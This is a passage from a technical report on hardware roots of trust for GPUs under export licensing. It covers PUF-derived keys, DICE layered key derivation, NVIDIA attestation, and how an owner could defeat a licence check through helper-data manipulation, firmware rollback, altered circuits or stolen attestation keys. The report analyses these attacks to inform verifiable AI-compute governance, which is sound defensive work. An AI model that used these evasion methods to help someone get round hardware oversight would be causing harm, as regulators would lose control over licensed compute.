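Now suppose 60% of cells start as 1. The reading with three 1s is more likely than the reading with two, so an attacker should guess a seed bit of 1. Across all possible readings, an attacker using this method guesses 68% of seed bits correctly with votes of five and 79% with votes of 15, so the larger votes that make the key more reliable also make it easier to guess. For the 15-cell design, the chance of guessing all 128 bits on the first try rises from 1 in 2^128 to about 1 in 2^44.

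*PUF for the Commons* (2023) found the same trade-off when it calculated the entropy, or unpredictability, left in keys from biased memory. Its 192-bit design kept 182 bits of entropy with no repetition and only 82 bits with 13 repetitions. Many memories are much less biased. In *SecuCode*'s 20 chips, 49.9% of bits were 1 on average. Temperature can shift the balance, but *Lightweight (Reverse) Fuzzy Extractor with Multiple Referenced PUF Responses* (2018) checked 23 memories at five temperatures and found very little extra leakage. Bias is manageable because a manufacturer can measure it on sample chips.

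Changes to the helper data are more worrying when the owner is the attacker. A GPU's owner may control the memory that holds the helper data, and can flip some of its bits, restart the chip and see whether it still signs correctly. If the owner flips two of the bits for a group of five cells, the vote can't correct any more errors, and a change in any of the other three cells will break the key. Repeating this shows which cells are noisy. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) warns that with some codes and decoders, this manipulation can leak a serious amount of information about the key. The 2008 definition of a fuzzy extractor doesn't cover such attacks, since Dodis and colleagues left active attacks on the public string to other work.

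### Heat and ageing

A factory enrols a chip once, but the chip may then run hot for years. Temperature and wear both shift the switching voltages of transistors, so cells that were nearly balanced at enrolment may start to return the other value. Rereading these cells does not correct the errors, because the new value is now the one they usually return.

Error correction hides the drift until key recovery is close to failing. If noise in the BCH design above rises from 10% to 15%, the failure rate rises from 1 in 2.3 million to about 1 in 600. Designers therefore have to size the code for the oldest and hottest chip they expect. *SecuCode* tested its memories from −15°C to 80°C, taking 100 readings at each of five temperatures, but these tests don't measure the effect of wear.

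*Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT* (Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues, 2026) describes an FPGA prototype that protects a random seed with a ring-oscillator PUF and majority voting. If the PUF has drifted too far to correct, the chip derives a key that does not match the manufacturer's certificate, and it does not start, so it never runs under a wrong identity. In tests, the chip recovered a 512-bit key a million times without a failure, though the environmental tests of the PUF only covered 10°C to 50°C. Leaving out the least reliable 10% of oscillator comparisons cut the noise from at most 2% to at most 0.2%.

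A chip that stops in this way needs a new enrolment. In Sisinni and colleagues' design, deleting the old certificate and helper data makes the chip generate a fresh key at the next start and request a certificate for it from the manufacturer. Remote renewal requires the chip to prove its identity with its old key, which a worn-out chip no longer has. A worn-out GPU in a foreign data centre would therefore have to be sent back to a trusted party, as for a first enrolment.

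### Sanctum: a key that exists only during start-up

Sanctum is an experimental processor from MIT with a trusted execution environment (TEE). In *Secure Boot and Remote Attestation in the Sanctum Processor*, Lebedev, Hogan and Devadas (2018) derived its signing key from a PUF. They assumed that the manufacturer builds the chip honestly but wants to learn its private key.

At enrolment, code in the chip's permanent memory generates a random 128-bit secret $s$. It also reads a string $e$ from the PUF, which has 256 pairs of ring oscillators in one version and 512 in the other. It then publishes helper data $b$:

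$$b = As + e \pmod 2$$

$A$ is a public table of random bits, the same for every chip. Each row gives one equation about the 128 unknown bits of $s$, with an unknown PUF bit added, so $A$ and $b$ are of little use without the chip. The code hashes $s$ to produce a compact elliptic-curve key pair for signing. The manufacturer signs the public key, and the chip erases $s$ and the private key.

Enrolling the same PUF many times could reveal information about $e$, so the manufacturer must set a fuse, which holds no secret, to limit enrolment to one run.

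Each time the chip restarts, it reads the oscillators again. Sanctum's method avoids unreliable bits instead of correcting them. The sign of the difference between two oscillators' counts gives a bit, and the size of the difference indicates how reliable that bit is, since a large difference is unlikely to change sign. The chip keeps the most reliable bits and needs only 128 correct equations to solve for $s$. A random set of 128 equations has a unique solution 28.88% of the time, so the chip tries about three and a half sets on average. It then substitutes $s$ into the full formula and tries again if the result is too far from $b$.

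The private key has one job before the chip destroys it:

1. The start-up code loads the trusted part of the boot image, which will handle attestation, and hashes it.
2. From this hash and the device's private key, it derives a second key pair for that software.
3. The device key signs the hash and the second public key.
4. The code erases the device's private key from memory, blocks further readings of the PUF until the next reset, and starts the software.

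The software answers remote challenges with the second key. If an owner loads modified software, that software gets a different key pair, and the signed hash reveals the change. The modified software cannot leak the device key, which is no longer available by the time it runs.

Lebedev and colleagues measured the PUF on an FPGA at a room temperature of 72°F (22°C). They read 512 oscillator pairs 1,024 times over several hours and several power cycles. About 1% of the pairs were unreliable, and the 90% with the highest confidence produced no errors. Across four boards, 51 of the 512 bits had the same value on every board, compared with the 64 expected from independent random bits. They did not vary temperature or voltage. Earlier work that covered the range of conditions in a car recommended 450 pairs, so Lebedev and colleagues also built the larger version.

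The overhead was small. The start-up code took up about 75 kilobytes, compared with 53 kilobytes for a version that used a random key without a PUF. In a simulated one-gigahertz system, the whole process took less than 2.4 seconds, including about 2.35 seconds to wipe a gigabyte of memory.

These results support using a PUF to keep the key from the manufacturer, but a PUF offers less protection against an owner with a laboratory. While the start-up code runs, the secret and the private key are in main memory. Lebedev and colleagues assume that only the processor can read that memory, but an owner could tap the wires between the processor and the memory chips. They suggest encrypting the memory where this is a risk, though the prototype does not do so.

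### JANUS: using the PUF in every report

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Teamwork Makes TEE Work* that using a PUF only to generate a key adds little, because an attacker who copies the derived key can forge reports without the PUF. Their alternative, JANUS, makes the PUF a second root of trust alongside the TEE's ordinary key.

In JANUS, the chip feeds the measurement of its software into the PUF as a challenge. The TEE then signs the PUF's response with its key, instead of signing the measurement itself. The verifier checks the signature, hashes the response together with the device's identifiers, and compares the result with a hash recorded at enrolment. JANUS keeps these hashes on a blockchain so that several verifiers can check them. Someone who has stolen only the TEE's key cannot calculate the response. The messages are encrypted, so an eavesdropper cannot collect challenge-response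 pairs to model the PUF.

Zhang and colleagues built a JANUS prototype from a Dell server with an Intel TEE, a small microcontroller as the verifier, and a PUF on a separate FPGA board. One exchange took about 5 milliseconds on the server and 510 on the microcontroller, nearly all of it for signatures. The prototype used an interpose PUF, a design that attackers broke in 2020, but JANUS can use other designs. Its defence depends on keeping the PUF's inputs and outputs sealed inside the chip, whereas the prototype's PUF sent its responses over a serial cable.

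Using JANUS for chip-level controls would raise two further problems. First, its security proof assumes a noiseless PUF, but a real PUF would need helper data for each measurement it had to answer. Second, each firmware update changes the measurement, and nobody can predict the PUF's response to the new one. The regulator would therefore have to collect a new value from every chip after every update, even though the chips would already be with their owners.

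JANUS makes a stolen key insufficient on its own, but the PUF's response to a given measurement is always the same. An attacker who broke far enough into the TEE to copy both the key and the response could therefore reuse the response without the PUF. JANUS also cannot replace the TEE, because the PUF works only from inside it.

### PUF keys and fused keys

Most commercial TEEs start from a key in fuses. Intel's SGX, for example, has two root keys in the processor's fuses and derives its attestation key from one of them, according to *TeeMAF* (2026). The two approaches compare as follows:

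| | Key in fuses | Key from a PUF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored with the power off | The key, possibly in disguised form | Helper data and a certificate |
| Who has known the key | Whoever wrote it, unless the chip generated it | Nobody, if the chip enrols itself honestly |
| Cost | A few hundred fuses and a step in the factory | Hundreds or thousands of cells or oscillators, error correction and storage for helper data |
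| Reliability | The same value at every reading | Depends on noise, heat and wear |
| Exposed while in use | The key, in circuits or memory | The same, plus the PUF reading |

The first row shows the clearest advantage of a PUF. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* warns that an attacker can photograph fuses under a microscope. With a PUF, the attacker has to get the secret from a working chip or measure the PUF itself, and probing most designs is likely to change the response. This makes the attack harder but not impossible, since researchers have copied SRAM PUFs in the laboratory.

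The second row is weaker evidence for PUFs than it looks, because a chip without a PUF can also generate a random key internally and burn it into its own fuses, so that no one in the factory sees it. Apple's Secure Enclave, the security processor in its phones, starts from a random number of this kind. With either method, the regulator has to trust that the manufacturer built the generator as described and did not leave a way to read the key.

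PUFs don't always save storage either. Wang and Orshansky, in *Efficient Helper Data Reduction in SRAM PUFs via Lossy Compression*, point out that some FPGAs have no large permanent memory except fuses, so the helper data has to be stored in them. The BCH design above needs 1,890 bits of helper data to protect a 128-bit key. A GPU could keep the helper data in ordinary flash memory on its circuit board, but then the owner could alter or delete it.

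For a chip-level control, the last row probably matters most. A GPU has to use its key whenever it answers the regulator, and a software flaw or a measurement of the chip's power use can then expose the key, whether it comes from a PUF or is stored in fuses. Sanctum shortens this exposure by using the device key only at start-up. This technique doesn't require a PUF, since Lebedev and colleagues say that their start-up and attestation steps work equally well with a stored key.

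PUFs are already common in smaller chips. Zhang and colleagues list products from Intel, NXP and Xilinx, and the Xilinx chips use a PUF to encrypt other keys. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs use fused keys instead, as documented for Hopper, the H100's generation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the same approach for Blackwell, the next generation, with a private signing key that goes into the chip's fuses at the factory and that neither the host computer nor any code can read. It does not specify whether the GPU generates that key itself, and it does not cover Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor.

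## How a chip attests to the firmware it runs

A GPU with a signing key, whether stored in fuses or derived from a PUF, can sign a hash of its firmware for a remote regulator. The hash is good evidence only if the GPU computes it before the firmware can interfere, and if altered firmware cannot use the key that signs for the approved version.

### Who does what

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out a general model of the procedure. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334. It is an informational document, not a formal standard. It defines roles and vocabulary but no message format. Applied to a licensed GPU, the main roles are:

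- The *attester* is the GPU, the prover that produces evidence about itself.
- The *endorser* is normally the manufacturer, which vouches for the GPU's hardware by certifying its key.
- The *reference value provider* publishes the measurements that approved firmware should produce. This is usually the manufacturer too.
- The *verifier* checks the evidence and issues a signed result.
- The *relying party* acts on the result, for example by renewing the licence.

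A regulator could be both verifier and relying party, or leave the checking to a specialist service. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the owner sends the evidence to the service, gets a signed result and shows it to the regulator. In the background-check model, the regulator receives the evidence and forwards it to the service. In both models the regulator should choose the nonce, because otherwise the owner could present an old result.

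An endorsement covers every genuine chip from the same manufacturer, which may be too many. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. A regulator would need a list of the GPUs sold under the licence condition. Without that list, the owner could answer with any genuine GPU.

### Measuring each stage before it runs

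Suppose the licensed GPU starts in three stages. Code that nobody can change runs first and starts a loader, $F_1$. The loader starts the main firmware, $F_2$, which contains the licence check.

The permanent code hashes the loader before starting it, and the loader hashes the main firmware before starting that. Each stage hashes the next because an altered stage that measured itself could report the approved hash. Each stage must also be unable to change the hash that the previous stage recorded for it. When the regulator's nonce arrives, the GPU signs it together with both hashes, $H(F_1)$ and $H(F_2)$, and the verifier compares the hashes with the reference values.

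Suppose the owner changes the one instruction in $F_2$ that slows the GPU down. The loader then records a different hash for $F_2$. The owner could also alter the loader to report the approved hash, but then the permanent code would record a different hash for the loader. The chain stops at the permanent code because nothing measures it. The permanent code is part of the root of trust, and the verifier has to rely on what the manufacturer says about it.

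### Keys that change with the firmware

This procedure has a weakness if all the stages share one key, because a stage that can use the key can sign any hash it likes. Layered key derivation gives each stage a different secret. The best-known design is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from an industry standards body. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines the first step, and later stages can repeat it:

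$$S_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(U,\ H(F_1)), \qquad S_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(S_1,\ H(F_2))$$

$U$ is a secret unique to the chip, often stored in fuses. HMAC is a hash function that takes a secret as well as data, and nobody can practically work back from its output to the secret. The GPU would start like this:

1. After a reset, the permanent code reads $U$ and hashes the loader.
2. It calculates $S_1$, blocks all access to $U$ until the next reset, and erases any copies from memory.
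3. It starts the loader and passes it $S_1$.
4. The loader hashes the main firmware, calculates $S_2$, and passes that on in the same way.

Each stage turns its secret into a key pair. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes a version in which the permanent code also uses $U$ to derive the device's permanent identity key. Each stage then signs a certificate containing the next stage's hash and public key. The verifier can follow these certificates from the identity key to the last stage.

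If the owner changes a single byte of $F_2$, then $H(F_2)$ changes, and so do $S_2$ and the key pair derived from it. The loader's certificate for the new key contains the altered hash. To sign as the approved firmware, the altered firmware would need the old $S_2$, which it cannot calculate without $S_1$. The loader must erase $S_1$ before the firmware starts. Changing the loader changes $S_1$ and every secret after it.

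Genuine firmware updates change the keys too. The regulator does not have to enrol the GPU again, because the identity key stays the same and the new keys can be verified through the certificate chain.

The design also limits the damage from a leak. If a flaw in the approved loader exposes $S_1$, an attacker can calculate $S_2$ for any firmware and impersonate the chip. Fixing the loader changes its hash and therefore $S_1$, and the old $S_1$ doesn't help the attacker find the new one. The manufacturer can't recover this way if the flaw is in the engine that does the first calculation. The Trusted Computing Group allows manufacturers to update that engine, but nothing measures it, so an update normally leaves the derived secrets unchanged.

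### How NVIDIA's GPUs do it

NVIDIA publishes overviews of its attestation system but few internal details. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed how the system works on the H100. They modified NVIDIA's open-source driver to log what passed between the host and the GPU, captured certificates and reports, and compared the results with the company's patents.

Much of the GPU's firmware comes from the host computer. At each startup, the driver passes the firmware files to a small security processor on the GPU, which checks NVIDIA's signature before running them. An owner who controls the host can therefore choose which files to send, but the GPU should reject any that NVIDIA has not signed.

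The device identity key is in fuses. The GPU combines its fused secret with certain firmware measurements to derive a separate attestation key, much as in DICE, and the attestation key signs the reports. A full check runs as follows:

1. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate, which contains the public attestation key, and the device identity certificate. The driver supplies NVIDIA's provisioner, model and root certificates.
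2. The verifier discards the root certificate it received and uses its own copy. An altered driver could otherwise supply a false root, and with it a whole false chain.
3. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks an online NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
4. It requests the report and checks its signature. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some piece of firmware or configuration, and a block of data that identifies the firmware and driver versions.
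5. It uses the versions to download two reference manifests from NVIDIA. One is for the driver and the other for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's circuit board. NVIDIA signs the manifests, and the verifier checks those signatures and certificates too.
6. It compares the records with the values that the manifests allow. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 fields that the verifier can return for each GPU. They include the driver and VBIOS versions, whether the nonce matched, whether the measurements matched, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled.

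The verifier normally runs on the same computer as the GPU, inside the customer's confidential virtual machine, a TEE that holds a whole operating system. This suits a cloud customer, but a regulator can't trust the virtual machine or the computer, because the GPU's owner controls both. The regulator's verifier therefore has to run somewhere else.

The source of the nonce matters for the same reason. Intel offers a service that checks NVIDIA GPUs, and in its GPU-only mode, client software at the customer's end generates the nonce (Intel, 2026). An owner could modify that software to reuse an old nonce along with an old report, so a regulator would have to supply its own nonce.

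The "driver" manifest is also easy to misread. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the GPU still passed attestation after they loaded a modified kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs in the host's operating system. A reply explained that the measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the kernel driver. GPU attestation therefore could not verify a licence check in the kernel driver. The check would have to be in the GPU's firmware, as in Petrie's design, or the regulator would also need evidence from the host's processor. Intel can combine the two kinds of evidence in one result.

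### From one GPU to eight

The first software for the H100 limited this system to one GPU, so Gu and colleagues, who had a machine with eight H100s, could test only one at a time in confidential mode. That limit no longer applies, though it often appears in older descriptions of the system.

NVIDIA first added a mode called Protected PCIe for H100-generation machines with eight GPUs and four switches, the chips that connect the GPUs to each other. According to NVIDIA, attestation in this mode measures both the GPUs and the switches. Traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a mode for the newer Blackwell generation that also encrypts this traffic, for up to eight GPUs. Software for this mode came later. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user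 could not get the links between eight GPUs to work in confidential mode, but later confirmed that their eight-GPU systems worked with the 590 series of the driver.

By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had run large models across eight B200s in confidential computing mode (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their speed when running models and 10% to 13% when training them. The tests show that the mode is practical, but they did not examine its security or measure attestation.

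Intel supports attesting up to eight H100s or B200s in a single request. Its sample result for Blackwell contains one overall verdict and a separate entry for each GPU, listing the GPU's identifier, firmware versions and measurement result. All the entries share one nonce. Google Cloud has separate report formats for single GPUs, Protected PCIe and the newer multi-GPU mode. NVIDIA announced its next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, in January 2026, and VentureBeat reported that it extends confidential computing to a rack of 72 GPUs.

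Each request can cover at most eight GPUs, so a regulator could check 10,000 GPUs with 1,250 requests. But the overall verdict covers only the GPUs that the owner includes. If the owner removes the licence check from one GPU and leaves that GPU out of the request, the other seven still pass. The regulator has to compare the identifiers in the results with its list of licensed GPUs and ask about any that are missing.

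### Altered firmware, old firmware and an altered circuit

Suppose a future version of the GPU's firmware contains a licence check and NVIDIA publishes manifests for it. The owner could try to bypass the check by altering the firmware, reinstalling an older version, or altering a circuit while leaving the firmware unchanged.

| | Altered firmware | Old approved firmware with a flaw | Altered circuit |
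| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the GPU start? | No, unless the owner gets past secure boot | Yes, unless a version counter blocks it | Yes |
| Measurements | Do not match | Match the manifest for the old version | Match |
| Version in the report | Any version the altered code gives | Old | Current |
| What the verifier sees | No report, or a failed one | A pass with an old version number | An ordinary pass |

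If the owner changes the main firmware so that it ignores an expired licence, NVIDIA's signature no longer matches, the GPU does not run the file, and the regulator gets no report. If the owner gets past the signature check, the GPU starts, but measurement still exposes the change because the GPU's report contains a hash that is not in the manifest.

This defence works only if the code that takes the measurements is sound. If the owner compromises that code, or other code that can use the attestation key, the GPU can sign the approved hash while running something else. The Android Open Source Project likewise describes its own design as reliable only while the permanent code is uncompromised.

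The owner could reinstall an old firmware version that NVIDIA signed before it discovered a flaw that lets an attacker switch off the licence check. Secure boot would accept the signature. The fuse counter that records the oldest permitted version should block the file, but only if NVIDIA has moved the counter forward. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that the GPUs are meant to resist, but they don't explain how the GPUs resist it.

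If the old version does start, its measurements can still match, because the manifest service also covers old releases. An example on an IETF wiki page includes an entry for driver 535.104.05 on the H100's chip, and NVIDIA has since released the 550, 570 and 590 series. When the measurements match, the verifier reports success, and only the version number shows that the release is old.

NVIDIA could withdraw a flawed firmware version by revoking the certificate behind its manifest. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a revocation service that tells verifiers whether that certificate is still valid. A regulator can also set its own minimum version without waiting for NVIDIA. For example, Protected PCIe requires at least VBIOS 96.00.BC.00.01. If a regulator adopted that minimum, it would reject the machine that Gu and colleagues tested, which ran genuine but older firmware (96.00.61.00.01).

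The owner might then try to pass off the old firmware as the new version. Layered key derivation is meant to prevent this, because the old version gets a different attestation key and cannot calculate the new version's key. This protection is harder to judge for NVIDIA's GPUs, because Gu and colleagues found that "specific firmware measurements" go into the attestation key but do not list them. If the flawed component's measurement is not among them, the key stays the same across that component's versions. The owner's success then depends on whether the flaw gives them any control over what the GPU signs.

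**Altered circuit.** The owner tampers with the wires that feed the usage meter, so the licence never runs out. The firmware is unchanged, so the chip still passes the regulator's attestation check.

Attestation detects some hardware changes. The measurements cover fuses, and the result shows whether debugging is enabled. The GPU can read these settings as data and put them into a report, but it can't measure a wire this way because there is no file to hash. Nertney and Mandakolathur count only basic physical attacks as in scope, mainly devices that listen in on the connections between the GPU, the processor and memory.

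### What a matching hash leaves open

A newly signed report can contain old firmware measurements. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device can measure its firmware at start-up and store the values until a verifier asks for them. If the GPU starts on 1 March and the regulator sends a nonce on 28 March, a correct reply shows that the GPU signed the report on or after 28 March, but the hashes in it may still date from 1 March.

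Old hashes are less of a problem if the firmware cannot change after it is hashed. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's hardware prevents anyone from modifying the firmware between loading and the next reset. But an attacker who exploits a flaw while the firmware is running may only need to change the data it uses, such as the number of cycles left on the licence, which would leave the hash of the code unchanged.

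The GPU's firmware can also change right after the GPU replies. An owner could start it with the current firmware for a monthly check, then reset it and run the old, flawed version until the next check. More frequent checks would leave less time for this. If the regulator required a new report for every licence, checks would happen about every eight days under Petrie's sample licence. A version counter in fuses would work better, because it would prevent the old version from starting at all.

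A matching hash identifies the firmware but does not measure its quality. Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in NVIDIA's system when it was running genuine software. The driver and the GPU exchange commands through memory that the host can read and write. The commands' contents are encrypted, but the pointers to the next command are not, so a hostile host might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. A licence sent to the GPU this way would need its own protection, and the signature and serial number in Petrie's design would provide some.

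They also scanned about 4.2 million addresses through which the host can reach the GPU's control registers. In confidential mode, nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. These may be harmless, since the GPU needs some of them for routine management. Outsiders can't tell, because NVIDIA does not document what most of the registers do.

The attestation process has similar gaps. An NVIDIA talk assigned attestation to one of the GPU's security processors, while the company's patents assign it to another. Gu and colleagues think the choice makes no difference to security, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. What the measurements cover matters more. The forum user who loaded the modified driver also asked how to reproduce the reference values independently, but the reply did not explain how. NVIDIA is more open about some of its network hardware.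 Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* specifies that, for the BlueField-3 network processor, one hash covers the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and another covers the firmware that runs afterwards.

For a GPU, a regulator can confirm that a hash is on NVIDIA's list but can't work out from public documents what code produced it. To know that the approved firmware contains a working licence check, the regulator would need to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the published hash, or trust NVIDIA's claim that it does. The regulator would still depend on NVIDIA if it used another company's verifier. Intel, for example, normally forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA for checking, and even its local verifier gets the manifests and revocation status from NVIDIA.

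## Stolen keys and trust in the chip maker

A GPU's signed report can pass every check and still mislead a regulator if the manufacturer, or someone with access to its factory, has cheated. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* lists six things that users of commercial TEEs have to assume. Among them are that the company designed the chip as it claims, that the factory followed the design, and that nobody kept a copy of the root key. A regulator that oversees licensed GPUs takes similar claims on trust:

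| What the regulator assumes | Who could make it false | What would then pass as a licensed GPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The factory enrolled the right chips | A factory worker, or a contractor who programs the fuses | A computer holding a key that was never in a GPU |
| The certificate authority signs only genuine keys | Anyone who controls or steals the authority's private key | Any number of such computers |
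| The reference values describe honest firmware | Whoever writes the firmware or signs the manifests | A GPU whose licence check does nothing |
| The silicon matches the design | A supplier of circuit designs, or the factory that makes the chip | A GPU with a hidden way to switch the check off |

The manufacturer's certificate authority signs certificates for whatever public keys the factory sends. It never handles the chips, so it can certify a false key even if it is honest. A worker who adds an extra key to a day's list gets a valid certificate for it. An auditor could look for this by comparing the number of certificates with the number of chips that left the factory.

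Cloud customers have the same problem with reference values as a regulator that has only NVIDIA's list of hashes. Google publishes the firmware files for its confidential virtual machines and signs their measurements, but it keeps the source code private, as noted in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. Microsoft has published the source code for the equivalent layer in its cloud, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version was built from that code.

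A government with power over the manufacturer could order it to falsify any row of the table. An American export regulator has little to fear from such an order by its own government, but the foreign buyer might have reason to worry. In an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese officials would have to consider whether Washington had told NVIDIA to certify false keys for American data centres.

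The forum post suggests that the US government could also use a national security letter to make Intel or AMD hand over the signing keys of individual processors. Such a letter demands records and forbids the recipient to reveal the demand. The author calls this speculative, and it assumes that both companies keep copies of the keys. National security letters normally cover customer and transaction records, so a demand for keys would probably need another legal power. Such powers exist, and in 2013 a US court used one to order the email service Lavabit to surrender its private encryption keys.

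If each chip generates its own key and the manufacturer keeps no copy, it has no keys to hand over. The government could still order the certificate authority to certify a new key, which would work just as well for forging reports.

### What one stolen key allows

An owner who extracts the key from a single chip can use a program on an ordinary computer to sign reports in the chip's place, without needing an accomplice at the manufacturer.

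Suppose the owner has 10,000 GPUs, and extracting one key costs $1 million and ruins the GPU. If the regulator accepts any key with a valid NVIDIA certificate, a program with the extracted key can answer the regulator's checks for all the other GPUs. The owner can then remove the licence check from every one of them, at a cost of about $100 per GPU. The owner could also sell this service to other data centres, or buy it from someone else who had extracted a key.

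Now suppose the regulator keeps a register that lists each GPU's key and the site where the GPU belongs. The stolen key is then valid only for the GPU it came from. If the program uses that key for a second GPU, the regulator sees one identity twice and another missing. To free the second GPU, the owner has to extract that GPU's key without destroying the chip, because the key can't be used for any other GPU.

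Listing each GPU's site in the register prevents anyone from using a key stolen from one data centre to answer for a GPU in another, provided the regulator has evidence of where the answer came from. The regulator must also remove scrapped GPUs from the register, or their keys will remain valid after people stop guarding them.

Some real systems have used the looser rule. WireTap, an attack published in September 2025, extracted a signing key from an Intel processor. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers used a forged report to join the test network of the Secret Network blockchain and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. They recommended that such networks require some further permission instead of admitting arbitrary machines based on a report alone.

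According to the same post, its author can run Google's published firmware on a machine at home and get a report that looks like one from a Google data centre, because nothing in the report carries Google's signature. A valid report from an Intel processor shows that the processor is genuine, but not who has it.

### When the owner guards the machine

In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys, including attestation keys, from the TEEs of recent server processors. NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on those TEEs, so the stolen keys also defeated its GPU attestation and allowed AI workloads to run without TEE protection, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

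Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that, despite the research, the company still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. In a note on related attacks, Intel (2025) says its memory encryption provides limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and does not protect against altered or replayed data. Intel did not plan to assign those attacks a CVE, the public identifier normally given to a vulnerability. AMD also treats physical attacks as out of scope.

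This is a reasonable boundary for a company renting computers from Google, because an attacker would have to get the equipment past the armed guards and biometric locks that protect Google's data centres. Intel advises anyone relying on a report to find out what physical protection the machine has. That protection may not help a regulator that suspects the machine's owner, because the guards may work for that owner.

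TEE.fail took keys from the host computer's processor, not the identity key in the GPU's fuses. It therefore doesn't directly break a licence check in GPU firmware if the regulator relies only on the GPU's report. A check in the kernel driver, which runs on the host, would be exposed. The GPU's key has not been tested against a regulated owner trying to extract it, and NVIDIA's stated protection doesn't cover an attacker who opens the chip package.

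### Limiting the damage from a theft

The first step is to give every chip its own key, as NVIDIA already does. The benefit depends on how the manufacturer protects those keys. In March 2026 a researcher said he had extracted a "Global Wrapping Key" from one of Intel's low-cost Gemini Lake processors. That key decrypts the processor's individual SGX key. If many chips share such a wrapping key, anyone who extracts it from one chip can decrypt the individual keys of all the others, provided they can also read the encrypted copies. Intel (2026) replied that the work extended older, already mitigated attacks on a badly configured machine, and that only Gemini Lake and its successor were affected.

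Individual keys are also less useful if the attack is quick and leaves the machine working. TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, according to the forum post. If 10,000 GPUs sit in servers of eight and each server needs one attack, one person could attack all 1,250 servers in about 313 hours, or eight working weeks. The register of keys would still force the owner to attack every server, which gives insiders more chances to notice and report it.

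The certificate authority can revoke a stolen key's certificate once someone discovers the theft, but a careful thief has good reason to hide it. The regulator might still detect the theft by noticing the same identity responding from two sites, or a report from a GPU that it knows has been scrapped. Even when a flaw is public, verifiers can take a long time to account for it. In 2022, SGX.Fail found that vulnerable Intel machines were still passing as trusted months after the flaws became public.

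Revoking one GPU's key makes that GPU useless to a licensed owner, who may be innocent. Revoking a whole model's certificate would do the same to every owner. TEE.fail makes this choice especially unattractive, because an update can't repair the affected processors. For Gemini Lake, Intel chose a milder response and said its attestation service would refer to a security advisory for the affected chips. The verifier can then decide whether to keep accepting them.

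A regulator might prefer to give the chip a new identity. Intel's TEEs have a factory reset that generates a new platform identifier. The forum post describes a planned Intel scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the company running a machine signs a statement that it controls the processor with a given identifier. After a reset, the old statement no longer matches, so reports forged under the old identity fail. At the time of the post, Intel had published the scheme, but the tools to use it were not yet available.

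If the owner signs the endorsement, the regulator knows whom to hold responsible but has no independent evidence about the machine. An inspector could sign instead, after watching the reset and checking the hardware. Each re-enrolment would require a visit or a shipment, and an owner with the same equipment could still steal the new key after the inspector left.

Using several independent signers would reduce dependence on any one key or company. Intel's combined CPU and GPU results already include a separate verdict signed by NVIDIA, so an attacker has to get past both companies' checks to forge the whole result. But each company vouches for a different component, so Intel's signature does not correct a false NVIDIA verdict on the GPU.

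Requiring two organisations to sign the same claim would give more useful protection. For example, the regulator could keep its own certificate for each GPU, recorded at the factory. The GPU could also refuse firmware unless both NVIDIA and an outside reviewer had signed it. The reviewer would need access to NVIDIA's source code, and urgent security fixes would have to wait for the second signature. To protect against a government order, the signers would also need to be in different countries, whereas Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American.

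In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues start from this distrust between states. One of their schemes would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and run confidential computations for both sides in a separate data centre that both have checked. Hardware that does only one job should be easier for both sides to inspect than a GPU, though somebody still has to build and install it. They class rules for computation in data centres as unverifiable today, but think serious effort could make them verifiable within a few years.

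### Open designs and hidden circuits

Outsiders can't check a secret design for deliberate weaknesses, so some engineers publish the design of the root of trust. OpenTitan, which Google started with the British non-profit lowRISC, is an open design for a complete security chip. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, an open design for a block inside a larger processor. The block measures firmware at start-up and derives keys in layers, as in DICE. A regulator could study the circuits and boot code of either design and, if the firmware builds reproducibly, calculate the expected measurements itself.

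An open root of trust covers only a small part of a licensed GPU. The designs of the usage meter and the circuit that slows the chip could still be secret, and both are natural places to hide a way around the licence. Publishing a design also doesn't show that the factory followed it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* describes two ways a hidden circuit can get into a chip. The designer of a bought-in block can add an undeclared function, or the manufacturer can change the design during production. Publishing the block's design as well helps with the first, but finding a change made in production requires inspecting the silicon.

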